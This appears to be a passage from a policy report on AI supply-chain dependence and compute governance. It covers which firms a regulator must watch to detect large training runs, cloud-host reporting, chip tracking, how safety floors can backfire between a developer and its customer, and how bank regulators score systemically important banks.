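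Changing chips is harder than changing hosts, because the developer's software has to run efficiently on the new type. Anthropic has already done this work for several types of chip, and in July 2026 it agreed to buy up to 2 gigawatts of capacity from AMD, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD* (2026). Anthropic may therefore be able to replace Nvidia's chips within months if other suppliers have enough to sell. SpaceXAI, which mainly uses Nvidia, would probably need longer.

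A developer that can use every type of chip may still depend on one manufacturer. TSMC makes advanced chips for Nvidia, AMD and Google. These companies can replace one another as designers, but all three would lose production if TSMC stopped. New factories take years to build, so replacing TSMC would take longer than replacing any one cloud host or chip designer.

### Estimating the risk from incomplete data

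Few governments have records as detailed as Hungary's, so researchers have tested whether less detailed data would work. Industry totals alone are not enough. *Estimating the loss of economic predictability from aggregating firm-level production networks* (2023) found that using them instead of Hungarian firm-level data caused errors of up to 37% in estimated losses from a shock modelled on the COVID-19 pandemic.

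In *Inferring firm-level supply chain networks with realistic systemic risk*, Fessina, Cimini and colleagues (2024) hid the links between firms in Ecuador's real supply network and generated new ones at random, keeping each firm's sales and the amount it bought from each industry. From the generated networks, they correctly identified 7 of the 10 riskiest firms in the real one. Models that used less information overestimated the risk.

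Devetak and Mandel (2026), in *Industry Aware Firm Level Network Reconstruction*, had much less success in Hungary when they combined firms' total sales and purchases with a public table of trade between industries. Their four methods found almost none of the 10 riskiest firms and just over a third of the top 100. The methods also overstated the average firm's risk about 17-fold. Devetak and Mandel attribute part of the gap to the public table, which does not match the flows between actual firms.

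Leaving small suppliers out of the network also exaggerates risk, because a buyer might turn to them in an emergency. When Bhattathiripad and Veetil deleted every link worth less than 1% of a buyer's spending, the average loss from the riskiest 0.1% of American firms rose from 0.09% to 0.17% of output. They recommend treating estimates from partial networks as upper bounds.

That advice may not hold for a map of the AI industry built from news reports. Omitting an alternative host makes the known hosts look more critical than they are, but a firm missing from the map gets no score, even if it is the only maker of an essential part. Diem and colleagues suggest surveying firms about how badly losing particular inputs would affect them. This would be a large task for a national economy but a manageable one for a few dozen AI developers and cloud hosts. They could also name the suppliers they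 could not replace within a month or a year.

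## Whom must a regulator watch to see every large training run?

Depending on essential inputs makes an industry fragile but also easier to watch. If a training run needs a chip supplier, a cloud host and a developer, a regulator can in principle learn about it from any of the three. To see every run, the regulator needs to watch at least one participant in each. A set of firms that meets this condition is called a hitting set.

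In the invented industry, a run can take six paths: N-A-X, N-A-Y, N-A-Z, N-B-X, N-B-Y and N-B-Z. The minimal sets that cover all six are {N}, {A, B} and {X, Y, Z}. Each is a complete layer, and watching one complete layer is enough because every path passes through every layer. Every other set that covers all six contains one of these three, because a set that leaves out N, one cloud and one developer misses the path through them.

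Removing any of these three sets would also stop all training, but an incomplete layer is more useful for monitoring runs than for stopping them. Suppose X and Y train at cloud A and Z trains at cloud B. If A closes and B has room, X and Y can move there and no run is lost, but watching A reveals two of the three runs. N and A are complements in production, but they overlap in monitoring because a regulator that already watches N sees no additional runs by watching A.

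This changes if developers want to hide their training runs. If the regulator watches only cloud A, they can all move to cloud B, and the regulator sees nothing. A regulator that can inspect only one cloud at a time would do better to choose it at random each time. If developers could not predict the choice, this would catch half of the hidden runs on average.

### Finding a small set in a larger industry

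The general problem is to find the smallest hitting set, which is the smallest group of participants that includes at least one from every activity. Richard Karp proved in 1972 that this problem is NP-hard. The earlier problem of finding k nodes that touch every link is a special case in which every activity has two participants.

The step-by-step (greedy) method for finding a key group also works here. Each step adds the node that takes part in the most activities not yet covered. Suppose there are m activities and the smallest set that covers them all has k nodes. As before, each step leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/k of the uncovered activities, so at most m(1 − 1/k)ᵗ remain after t steps. This number is below 1 once t reaches k ln m, so every activity is covered by then. With 100 activities, the method therefore needs at most about 4.6 times as many nodes as the smallest set.

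When no activity has more than three participants, another method has a better guarantee. It picks any activity with no watched participants, adds all its participants to the watched set, and repeats until every activity has at least one. The picked activities have no participants in common, so even the smallest possible set must include a different participant for each. The method adds at most three for each, so its set is at most three times as large as the smallest.

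If N is abroad and out of the regulator's reach, the greedy method picks A, which is on three of the six paths, and then B. This is the pair it missed when the aim was to stop runs.

A computer can solve the problem exactly for a few dozen firms, so the harder task is listing which hosts supply which developers. The six real developers whose suppliers appear in the earlier table use eight hosts between them. Watching the six developers covers all these relationships. No smaller set of hosts and developers does, because a regulator must watch at least one member of each of six pairs that have no member in common, counting a company's lab and its data centres separately: OpenAI and Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon, Google DeepMind and Google, Meta's lab and Meta, SpaceXAI and SpaceX, and Cohere and Oracle.

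By this count, a regulator should watch the developers, but the count includes only developers the regulator already knows about. An unknown developer still has to get compute from somewhere, which is the main reason to watch hosts or chips as well.

### What each layer can see

A firm can take part in a run without knowing much about it. These are the records a regulator could expect from each layer:

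| Question | Chip supplier | Cloud host | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bought the chips? | Yes | Its own purchases | Only if it owns them |
| Who is using them now? | Usually not | The customer's account | Yes |
| How much compute did the customer use? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Was it training a model? | No | Probably, for large runs | Yes |
| What were the data, the purpose and the test results? | No | No | Yes |

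According to Heim and colleagues, customers can fake much of their identifying information, but can hardly alter the cloud host's billing record of which machines they used and for how long. They could disguise patterns in power use and network traffic, but doing so would probably slow training.

To estimate a customer's compute, a host multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the fraction of that speed they achieve and the time in use. For example, 50,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, running at 40% of that speed for 60 days, perform about 10²⁶ operations. No single run by the customer on the host's machines can have used more than this total, so the host can immediately rule out large training runs by most customers without knowing what they did with the chips.

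Identifying what the remaining customers are doing is less reliable. Heim and colleagues cite software that was 95% accurate at distinguishing AI workloads across ten model designs, but researchers had generated most of the test data by running the workloads themselves, on few types of hardware. Even 95% accuracy may be too low. Suppose a host checks 1,000 large jobs, 10 of which are frontier training runs, using software that is right 95% of the time for both kinds of job. The software will flag nine or ten of the real runs and about 50 other jobs, so roughly five in six alerts will be false.

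### Why the records have to be joined

The regulator can use each layer's records to find companies in the next. Suppliers' sales records show which hosts, including new ones such as Volta, have large numbers of chips. Hosts' records show which customers use a lot of compute. The regulator can then ask those customers what they are training.

Comparing companies' records also exposes gaps. Suppose N reports delivering 100,000 chips to cloud A, while A reports renting out 70,000 and keeping 10,000 idle. The remaining 20,000 need an explanation, although neither report looks suspicious alone. Or suppose A billed developer X for 10²⁶ operations, but the runs X has declared add up to only 4 × 10²⁵. The unexplained 6 × 10²⁵ could include an undeclared run of 10²⁵ operations, but not one of 10²⁶.

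*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes a similar calculation for checking a limit on training. A data centre would account for enough of its chips' working time to show that the rest could not have supported a forbidden run. Inspectors would need only to keep the unexplained time small, not to understand every job.

A regulator is less likely to miss a training run if both the developer and its cloud host report it. If the developer fails to report one run in five and the host independently fails to report one in ten, only one run in fifty goes unreported. But if the same people decide what both firms report, they may withhold both reports, so requiring the second adds little.

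A regulator that wants to watch two participants in every run of the invented industry must watch at least three firms, N, A and B. However, N can report only on its deliveries. If both participants must report on the run itself, the regulator has to watch both clouds and all three developers.

### Cloud hosts as intermediaries

Heim and colleagues propose that governments use cloud hosts as intermediaries, much as they require banks to check their customers and airlines to check their passengers. They give hosts four tasks:

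- protecting the models and data in their data centres;
- keeping records of who uses large amounts of compute;
- verifying customers' identities and their reports about large runs;
- enforcing rules by limiting or refusing access to compute.

A host could refuse to provide enough chips for a very large run until the developer proved that it had notified the government. Few hosts are suitable for such runs, each typically serves several developers, and most customers use too little compute to need checking. Heim and colleagues also suggest that a host could keep most records to itself and report only when it had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation.

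*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a more routine system, in which hosts add up each customer's compute, check the total against billed hours and report it twice a year. These reports could come too late to prevent anything, since a 60-day run that began just after one report would finish four months before the next. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, would therefore also have developers notify the government before a frontier run. He expects only a few companies to attempt such runs, each once or twice a year. Governments could encourage developers to notify them by making access to the newest chips conditional on doing so.

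The United States began to adopt parts of this approach in October 2023, when President Biden's Executive Order 14110 called for reports on very large computing clusters and on foreign customers who trained powerful models in American clouds. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) considers the order evidence that governments can administer such reporting, but adds that nobody has tested how accurate the reports would be if firms tried to evade it.

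Customer checks returned in November 2026, for a narrower purpose, in a rule from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires overseas data centres that use advanced American chip technology to investigate who owns their customers. They need a licence to supply significant compute to companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The rule makes hosts check identities and refuse service, but it depends mainly on where the customer is based, so it would not reveal an American developer's training run.

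*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites a criticism that customer checks by cloud hosts conflict with privacy rules. Heim and colleagues reply that frontier developers are a small number of companies, and that privacy laws such as the EU's protect people's data much more strictly than companies' data. This is a good answer for checks limited to very large customers, but not for a rule that covers everyone who rents a server. Companies may still object to revealing trade secrets, since a competitor could learn about their next model from the size and timing of a training run.

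### Tracking chips from the factory

A regulator could track chips instead of starting with hosts. Scher and Thiergart prefer this to searching for secret data centres, which may be hard to find and may be able to share a training run with other sites. The chip supply chain is also narrow. Ansari cites a count of fewer than two dozen plants that could make chips at or near the most advanced level (below 14 nanometres) in 2023.

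A chip register would give each advanced chip an identity at the factory and record every later owner and location until the chip is destroyed. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes a worldwide register and customer checks at cloud hosts in a plan for halting training above a compute limit. A register that began today would miss chips already delivered. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors count the chips in existing data centres and install cameras to ensure that none are removed. This is possible with current technology, but the owners would have to let the inspectors in.

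Timing a chip's replies could also help to prove where it is. A server sends a coded message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes no more than 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. The method fails if someone extracts the key and uses it to reply from another place.

In September 2026, *Tracking AI Chips*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), assessed such checks as a way to catch smugglers. It favours signals of this kind, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. It calls the cost feasible but not trivial, and warns that policymakers have paid too little attention to the method's weaknesses. It also recommends making one body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, however often the chip changes hands.

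The Chip Security Act, which the US Congress was considering in November 2026 as part of the annual defence bill, would require a way to check the location of exported chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements potentially infeasible. But Bill Foster, a member of Congress who supports the act, said Nvidia representatives had privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm this.

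The bill would also accept "periodic" inspections as one way to comply. Rehman (2026), a self-described non-expert, objects in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that an owner who knows the date can move the evidence before inspectors arrive. The objection is sound, and a regulator with one inspector should choose between clouds A and B at random for the same reason.

Location alone doesn't show what a chip is doing. Ansari assessed 20 methods for overseeing compute and rated eight usable now in at least some form. Most of these, such as host billing records, inspections and export controls, need no new hardware. A chip register still needs engineering work but no fundamental research.

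Secure meters that count each chip's operations are much further away. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years before enough chips have them. Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations, but Nvidia designed the counters to find faults, not to stop owners from falsifying the counts. Ansari based the ratings on published work rather than new tests or a survey of experts, so the dates are rough.

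For the next few years, chip records can show who has the capacity for a large run, but the regulator will have to watch hosts and developers to learn whether one is taking place. Chip supply could also become harder to track completely, because a register that left out Chinese factories would miss more compute as their chips improved.

### When there is no outside host, or more than one

A company that trains models in its own data centres has no outside host to report on it, and a few such companies own a large share of the world's AI compute. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to internal use, so that a company could not escape them by saying it had no customer. But the same company would then write both the host's and the developer's reports, and that company benefits from rapid progress and may prefer not to disclose it. Heim and colleagues also recommend more outside scrutiny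 in such cases, whistleblower protection, and rules to keep the hosting business sufficiently independent.

If cloud A owned developer X, N would be the only outside participant in a run that A and X carried out together. Electricity suppliers could provide another independent record. Ansari notes that power use can reveal a large computing cluster but cannot by itself distinguish AI training from, say, a climate simulation. Ansari also notes that no published study measures how often monitoring power use would raise false alarms.

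When a customer spreads work over several hosts, each host may see only a small job. If a customer performs 6 × 10²⁵ operations at each of two clouds, neither cloud sees more than 10²⁶, although the total is 1.2 × 10²⁶. Bank customers do the same when they split a large payment into several small ones to avoid a report. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* therefore recommends that hosts share information.

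Heim and colleagues also propose that hosts record how fast a customer is computing, since a customer that uses 50,000 chips at one host for two weeks could finish a very large run at another. The regulator can add up the parts of such a run only if it recognises the same customer at every host, even when the customer rents through subsidiaries with different names. The regulator also needs a complete list of hosts, and chip sales records are one of the few ways to discover a host that has not reported itself.

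## How should safety duties be divided along the chain?

Making a model safe takes work beyond monitoring its training, and often more than one firm can do that work. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and a company that builds a product on that model can add filters and further training. A law that demands this work from one firm may lead another to do less. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that the product can end up less safe than it would have been with no law.

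### A game between a developer and its customer

A developer G makes a general-purpose model, and a specialist D adapts it to a particular use, such as writing clinical notes. G moves first and brings the model to safety level s₀. D then raises it to s₁. Customers pay more for a safer product, so revenue is r × s₁, of which G receives a share δ and D the rest. The payoffs are

U_G = δrs₁ − c_G s₀²

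U_D = (1 − δ)rs₁ − c_D(s₁ − s₀)²

Because of the squares, each further improvement costs a firm more than the last. Either firm can walk away, and then both get nothing.

D stops improving the product when a little more safety would cost as much as D's share of the extra revenue, so it adds (1 − δ)r/(2c_D) whatever G has done. G can foresee this and invests δr/(2c_G). Suppose the firms split revenue equally, r is 4 and both cost coefficients are 1. Each firm then adds 1, safety is 2, and each earns 2 × 2 − 1 = 3.

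Both firms would gain from doing more. If each added 2, safety would be 4 and each would earn 4. Neither does, because each would pay the full cost of its extra work but receive only half the extra revenue. The economist Bengt Holmström found a similar problem in teams. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) explains that when effort is hidden and members split exactly what they produce among themselves, there is generally no sharing rule that leads all of them to make the efficient effort.

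### How a floor on one firm can lower safety

Now suppose that a regulator requires D's product to have a safety level of at least 1.8, which is below the 2 that the firms already reach. G can then invest nothing and leave D to choose between raising safety from 0 to 1.8, which earns D 3.6 − 3.24 = 0.36, and leaving the market, which earns it 0. D complies, so G earns 3.6 instead of 3, and safety falls from 2 to 1.8.

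Before the rule, D added 1 whatever G did, so any work G left out made the product less safe and cost G revenue. Under the rule, D has to make up the difference, so the floor has turned the two firms' investments into strategic substitutes.

Other floors have different effects:

| Floor on G | Floor on D | Safety added by G | Safety added by D | Final safety | G's payoff | D's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
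| None | None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.60 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.35 | 1.91 |
| None | 2.2 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 4.39 | 0 |
| 1.1 | None | 1.1 | 1 | 2.1 | 2.99 | 3.20 |
| 1.1 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 3.19 | 3.19 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If only D has a floor, a floor below 1.5 changes nothing, a floor between 1.5 and 2 lowers safety to that floor, and a floor above 2 raises safety. When the floor is above 2, however, G does just enough to keep D from leaving, and D earns nothing. Adding a floor on G helps only if it is high enough. For example, if D's floor is 1.8, G's floor would have to be about 0.78 to bring safety back to 2. A floor on G alone cannot lower safety in this game, because D adds 1 to whatever G delivers.

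A floor on D can backfire with other numbers too. Laufer and colleagues prove that with quadratic costs and any fixed split that gives both firms some revenue, some floor on D below the unregulated safety level will always lower safety. If the floor is only just below that level, G loses almost no revenue by doing the minimum but saves a substantial cost. They summarise the conditions as G investing something in safety without regulation and D making a profit.

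The range of harmful floors widens as G's share of revenue grows. If G received a quarter of the revenue instead of half, only floors between 1.75 and 2 would backfire. This is worrying for AI, where the developer may have the stronger position. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* that moving an application to another model can be costly if its maker has built it around the first model's quirks.

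### Why firms may want a rule that binds them both

Floors of 1.1 on G and 2.2 on D raise safety and leave both firms better off than they would be without regulation. The firms could not reach these levels by promising each other to invest more, because neither promise would be believable without a rule to enforce it. Once G had invested 1.1, D would earn 3.20 by investing only 2.1, compared with 3.19 by keeping its promise. G would then earn 2.99, less than the 3 it earns without any agreement, so it would not invest the extra 0.1.

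Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies call for regulation. Developers may also favor rules that bind only other companies, since G earns the most in the table when a strong floor binds D alone. A developer's support for regulation is therefore weak evidence that the regulation divides the work well.

They also simulated a version where both firms invest in performance as well as safety, solving 49,686 games with different floors and revenue shares. Safety fell when D's floor was just below the unregulated level and G's was much lower or absent. The rules that left both firms better off made roughly equal demands on them. In another example, with one developer and three specialists, a floor on the specialists alone made two of the three products less safe. Adding a floor on the developer prevented this.

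A firm may find it expensive to improve safety and performance at once, and in that case the firms specialise. If only G has a safety floor, G works on safety and D on performance, and if only D has one, they swap. The simulations explore one model's assumptions and contain no data on real firms, so a regulator can take them as a warning about setting a floor for only one firm but can't use them to choose the floor's level.

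### What changes when the firms bargain

So far, the revenue share has stayed at one half. In the paper, the firms negotiate it after the regulator announces the floors and before either firm invests, and floors can still reduce safety under several standard bargaining models. Bargaining lessens the problem in the worked example. Under Nash bargaining, the firms choose the share that maximizes the product of their payoffs. With a floor of 1.8 on D, they would cut G's share to just under 20%. At that share, G prefers to keep investing, and safety stays at 2. Floors between about 1.86 and 2 would still reduce safety.

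*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider with several competing customers. It finds that minimum standards raise safety and never backfire, whether they apply to the provider or to its customers. Tsoy attributes the difference from the earlier paper to that paper's quadratic costs and its lack of a direct model of competition and bargaining.

The order of events is probably important too. Tsoy's provider invests first and negotiates its fees afterwards, so a provider that skimps on safety has less to sell. Using the same order in the worked example removes backfiring. Suppose D keeps all the revenue and pays G a fixed fee, negotiated after G has invested, that splits the remaining gain equally. Without regulation, G adds 1 and D adds 2. A floor on D below 3 doesn't make G cut its investment, because half of D's extra compliance cost would come out of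 G's fee.

A regulator should therefore find out whether the firms agree on payment before or after the developer builds the model. Agreeing on a revenue share beforehand gives the developer much more reason to leave work to its customer than charging a fee for access to a finished model does.

Tsoy's results are compatible with regulating the provider, which may otherwise invest too little in safety because its fees do not capture the whole benefit of that work. Its customers, by contrast, generally invest more than would maximise the industry's profit, since fewer accidents help a firm win business from competitors. Strict standards reduce profits, which could slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market. Tsoy's model covers everyday failures such as bad advice and explicitly leaves out catastrophes.

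### Which duties belong to whom

In both models, D can make up for safety work that G has left undone. This is realistic for some tasks, such as filtering offensive answers, but an application company cannot stop a thief from copying the model from the developer's servers. If the weaker of the two firms' contributions determined final safety, D could not meet any floor when G did nothing, so G would lose its revenue by shirking. Backfiring is therefore mainly a danger for tasks that either firm could do.

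Economists who study accident law would place liability on whoever can reduce the expected harm at the lowest cost. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds, following the economist Steven Shavell, that when several parties can each reduce the harm, any party that isn't liable will tend to invest too little in doing so. Laufer argues in Fast Company Middle East that debates about which single actor is best placed to prevent harm miss the point. The game supports this for shared tasks, but asking who is best placed still works for a task that only one firm can do, such as guarding the developer's servers.

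Dividing liability after an accident is difficult because the firms' contributions are hard to separate. Hopkins and colleagues compare an adapted model to a soup, whose ingredients can't easily be recovered. A minimum safety standard for G avoids part of this problem if the regulator tests the model when G hands it over, before D changes it. G should also have to pass on its test results. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that users understand best how they will use a system but may not know about weaknesses found further up the chain.

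### Spending a limited budget on incentives

Some regulators have money to spend as well as rules to impose. They might subsidise security work, for example, and must then decide how to spread the subsidy over many firms. Galeotti, Golub and Goyal (2019), in *Targeting Interventions in Networks*, study a planner who changes the players' incentives and then lets them choose their own activity. In the simplest case, firm i's payoff is

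uᵢ = xᵢ(tᵢ + a Σⱼ gᵢⱼxⱼ) − ½xᵢ²

This is the game used earlier to find the key player, without rivalry. Now tᵢ, what firm i gains from each unit of activity regardless of what others do, can vary from firm to firm, and a can be negative, which makes the activities strategic substitutes. The planner can raise or lower each tᵢ at a cost equal to the square of the change, and the total cost cannot exceed a budget C. Large changes are disproportionately expensive, so influencing many firms a little is usually better than concentrating on one.

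In every network, certain patterns of change in the incentives tᵢ produce the same pattern of change in activity, multiplied by 1/(1 − aλ), where λ is the pattern's eigenvalue. With strategic complements, the pattern with the largest eigenvalue is magnified most. It weights each firm by its eigenvector centrality, a score proportional to the sum of its neighbours' scores. With strategic substitutes, the pattern with the smallest eigenvalue is magnified most, and neighbours in that pattern tend to have opposite signs. As the budget grows, the best intervention approaches whichever pattern is magnified most.

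In the invented industry, suppose that influence runs both ways along every link. The two extreme eigenvalues are then 2.83 and −2.83, and a large budget should change incentives in these proportions:

| | Complements (a = 0.2) | Substitutes (a = −0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Each cloud | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| N and each developer | +0.35 | +0.35 |
| Magnification | 2.30 | 2.30 |

When firms' safety efforts are complements, the planner encourages every firm, and encourages cloud hosts the most because they have the most neighbours to pass the encouragement on to. When efforts are substitutes, encouraging two neighbours is wasteful, since each does less when the other does more. The planner therefore encourages one side of each link and discourages the other. Which side depends on the firms' starting incentives, which the signs in the table assume are equal. A planner who mistook substitutes for complements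 and encouraged everyone would get a magnification of only 0.64.

These results assume that influence is equally strong in both directions, although the paper extends the method to one-way links. As before, they also assume that a is small enough for responses to die down, which here means between about −0.35 and 0.35. Finally, they assume that the firms' total payoff is proportional to the sum of their squared activities, as it is with the payoffs above.

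A "large" budget is also a demanding condition. If every tᵢ starts at 1, the paper's formula guarantees that the simple pattern for complements comes within 10% of the best result once the budget C exceeds about 6.5. At that point the planner is changing incentives by about as much as their starting value. With a smaller budget, the best intervention also depends on the firms' starting incentives, which a regulator may not know.

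The planner in this model maximises the firms' own payoffs. A regulator that wanted the most total security work would target firms by Katz-Bonacich centrality, which still favours the clouds but a little less. The advice for substitutes also needs adjusting, because it can imply negative activity. In the example, the clouds' activity would reach zero long before the budget was large, and no regulator would pay a cloud host to weaken its security. It would be more sensible to avoid subsidising two neighbours for work that either could do.

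### When identical firms need unequal treatment

Other safety work, such as protecting a model that both a host and a developer hold, fails unless everyone does their part. In *Incentives and Discrimination*, Winter (2003) studies how to motivate such a team when the person in charge, the principal, sees only whether the whole project succeeded. Winter finds that the cheapest way can be to reward even identical members differently.

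Winter illustrates this with three agents whose tasks must all succeed. An agent who works always succeeds, at a cost of about 1, while an agent who shirks succeeds half the time. Suppose the principal promises each agent 2 if the project succeeds. If the other two work, an agent's effort raises the project's chance of success from 1/2 to 1, which is worth 1 to the agent and just covers the cost. If the other two shirk, effort raises the chance only from 1/8 to 1/4, which is worth 0.25. Everyone may therefore shirk because they expect the others to.

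To rule this out, the principal can promise one agent 8, which makes effort worthwhile even if nobody else works. The second agent, knowing that the first will work, needs only 4, and the third needs 2, for a total of 14. With equal rewards, the same guarantee would require 8 each, or 24 in total. Winter proves that the cheapest scheme gives every agent a different reward exactly when returns are increasing, meaning that each additional worker raises the chance of success by more than the one before. Tiny differences between the agents can then determine who gets 8 and who gets 2.

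The total reward needed falls to about 4.5 (8/7, 4/3 and 2) if the agents act in turn and can see what earlier ones did. The first agent then has much more to lose by shirking, because it knows the other two would shirk too. Nobody can make up for its failure, whereas in the game between G and D, G could move first and leave its work to D because the floor forced D to make up for it. Requiring each firm to show the next one its safety work is therefore most valuable for tasks where every contribution is necessary.

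### Monitoring firms in groups

Better monitoring also reduces the cost. In Halac, Kremer and Winter (2021), *Monitoring Teams*, the principal can divide the agents into a limited number of groups and learn whether everyone in a group succeeded. Suppose there are four agents with the same chances of success as before. Effort costs two of them 1 and the other two 2. The principal's expected payments, if it wants to be sure that all four work, are:

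| How the principal groups the agents | Expected payments |
|---|---|
| All four together | 36 |
| Both low-cost agents with one high-cost agent, the other alone | 20 |
| Low-cost pair and high-cost pair | 18 |
| Two mixed pairs | 16 |
| Each agent separately | 12 |

An agent in a large group has more colleagues who might let it down, so it needs a larger reward. This extra reward grows at an increasing rate with group size, so equal groups are best. Pairing low-cost agents with high-cost ones helps because the low-cost agent can receive the stronger incentive, and the high-cost agent can then rely on its partner. If the principal only needed effort to be one of several possible outcomes, it would pay 12 however it grouped the agents.

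A regulator can't group firms freely, because inspecting a data centre naturally covers both the host and its customers there. Halac and colleagues also consider such constraints and find that, under them, high-cost agents tend to belong in smaller groups. A regulator with few inspectors should therefore look most closely at the firms for which security is most expensive.

Firms can also monitor one another. Gershkov and Winter (2015), in *Formal versus informal monitoring in teams*, show that peer monitoring can replace some of the principal's monitoring when efforts are complementary. But firms should not monitor one another in a circle. *Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production* (2026) finds that circular monitoring can let everyone shirk together, and that contracts designed to prevent such shirking arrange monitoring in a hierarchy. If a host and a developer audit each other, the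 regulator should still check one of them itself.

### What carries over to firms that negotiate

Winter's agents each decide alone, but a host and a developer can talk to each other. If the agents can coordinate, rewards of 2 each are enough to get them all to work. Each expects 0.25 if all three shirk and gets 2 − 1 = 1 if they all agree to work, and no agent gains by breaking that agreement. Firms that work closely together may therefore not need unequal treatment, but they could also agree to hide a failure from the regulator.

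Hatakeyama (2025), in *Incentives and discrimination*, finds that reorganising the work is another way to avoid unequal pay. In one example, two consultants must produce an analysis and a report. If each does one task, the project fails unless both work, but if each does half of both tasks, one consultant's effort is worth something even when the other shirks. When the principal can choose freely among such arrangements, the cheapest scheme pays everybody the same. This is hard to copy in AI, since a cloud host can't run half of a developer's safety tests without access to the model.

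Regulators also mostly impose duties and fines rather than pay rewards. The nearest equivalent of Winter's highest reward is a penalty heavy enough to make one firm do its part whatever the others do. By the reasoning of Halac and colleagues, this should be the firm that can do its part at the lowest cost, and the others can then rely on it. But firms can undo an unequal division of fines by contract. For example, a developer could require its customers to reimburse any fine it receives. A regulator that wants a particular firm to do the work should therefore require that firm to do it and test whether it has.

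## How do financial regulators identify firms that matter to the whole system?

Banks depend on one another too, and their regulators have long had to judge which banks could fail without endangering the financial system. Tarashev, Borio and Tsatsaronis (2009) contrast two such decisions in *The systemic importance of financial institutions*. In 1995, the Bank of England let the merchant bank Barings fail because it expected no material effect on other banks. In September 2008, American authorities rescued the insurer AIG because they feared its failure would harm the wider economy.

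The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities from many countries, has named the most important banks in advance since 2011. The Basel Committee, which writes international standards for banking supervisors, sets out the scoring method in *Global systemically important banks*. It scores banks on how much damage their failure would do and deliberately ignores how likely they are to fail.

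### Thirteen indicators and a cut-off

The score has five categories, each with a weight of 20%:

| Category | Indicators | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures | Size alone |
| Cross-border activity | Claims and liabilities outside the home country | Global reach |
| Interconnectedness | Assets and liabilities within the financial system; securities outstanding | Amount of business with other financial firms |
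| Substitutability | Assets in custody; payments; underwriting; trading volume | Share of services that others rely on |
| Complexity | Derivatives traded off exchanges; assets without observable prices; securities held for trading or sale | Cost and time needed to wind the bank up |

Each indicator is an amount in euros. The Committee divides the bank's amount by the total for a sample of at least 75 large banks and multiplies by 10,000, so a bank that handles 3% of the sample's payments scores 300 for payments. Indicators count equally within their category, except that underwriting and trading volume each count half as much as custody or payments. The bank's final score is the average of its five category scores.

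Banks that score above the cut-off of 130 go on the list, and their score places them in a "bucket" 100 points wide. The higher the bucket, the more capital the bank needs, meaning money from shareholders that can absorb losses. The FSB published the latest list on 25 November 2026, with these results according to 第一财经's *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026), a Chinese news report:

| Bucket | Score | Extra capital (% of risk-weighted assets) | Banks |
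|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 530–629 | 3.5 | None |
| 4 | 430–529 | 2.5 | JPMorgan Chase |
| 3 | 330–429 | 2.0 | Bank of America, BNP Paribas, Citigroup, HSBC, ICBC |
| 2 | 230–329 | 1.5 | Agricultural Bank of China, Bank of China, Barclays, China Construction Bank, Crédit Agricole, Goldman Sachs, UBS |
| 1 | 130–229 | 1.0 | 16 banks, including Deutsche Bank, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo |

The same 29 banks were on the 2025 list. BNP Paribas moved up a bucket and the Japanese bank MUFG moved down, mainly because of changes in complexity. Banks on the list also need more debt that can absorb losses in a failure and face stricter rules on how authorities could wind them up, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2024).

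Supervisors can override the score, for example to add a bank that falls below the cut-off, but the Basel Committee expects them to do so rarely. They must document how much damage the bank's failure would do, and cannot argue that the bank is unlikely to fail. A bank's home supervisor needs stronger evidence to lower its capital requirement than to raise it, while the reverse applies to foreign supervisors. This makes it harder for a country to favour its own banks or burden another country's.

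### How much dependence the score captures

Interconnectedness and substitutability come closest to measuring dependence, but they too measure how much business a bank does. A bank that doubled in every respect while the others stayed the same would nearly double its score. The indicators also leave out who each deal is with. A bank that owes €10 billion to one other bank gets the same score as one that owes €100 million to each of a hundred banks, although the first bank's failure would be much more likely to bring down another bank.

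Market share is only a rough guide to whether customers could switch providers. If clouds A and B each hosted half the work in the invented industry, A's share would be 50% whether or not B had room for A's customers.

A group's score is the sum of its members' scores, apart from details such as money they owe one another, so it cannot show whether two banks are complements or substitutes. The buckets partly make up for this by penalising concentration. Two banks that each score 100 need no extra capital, but if they merged, the new bank would score about 200 and need an extra 1%.

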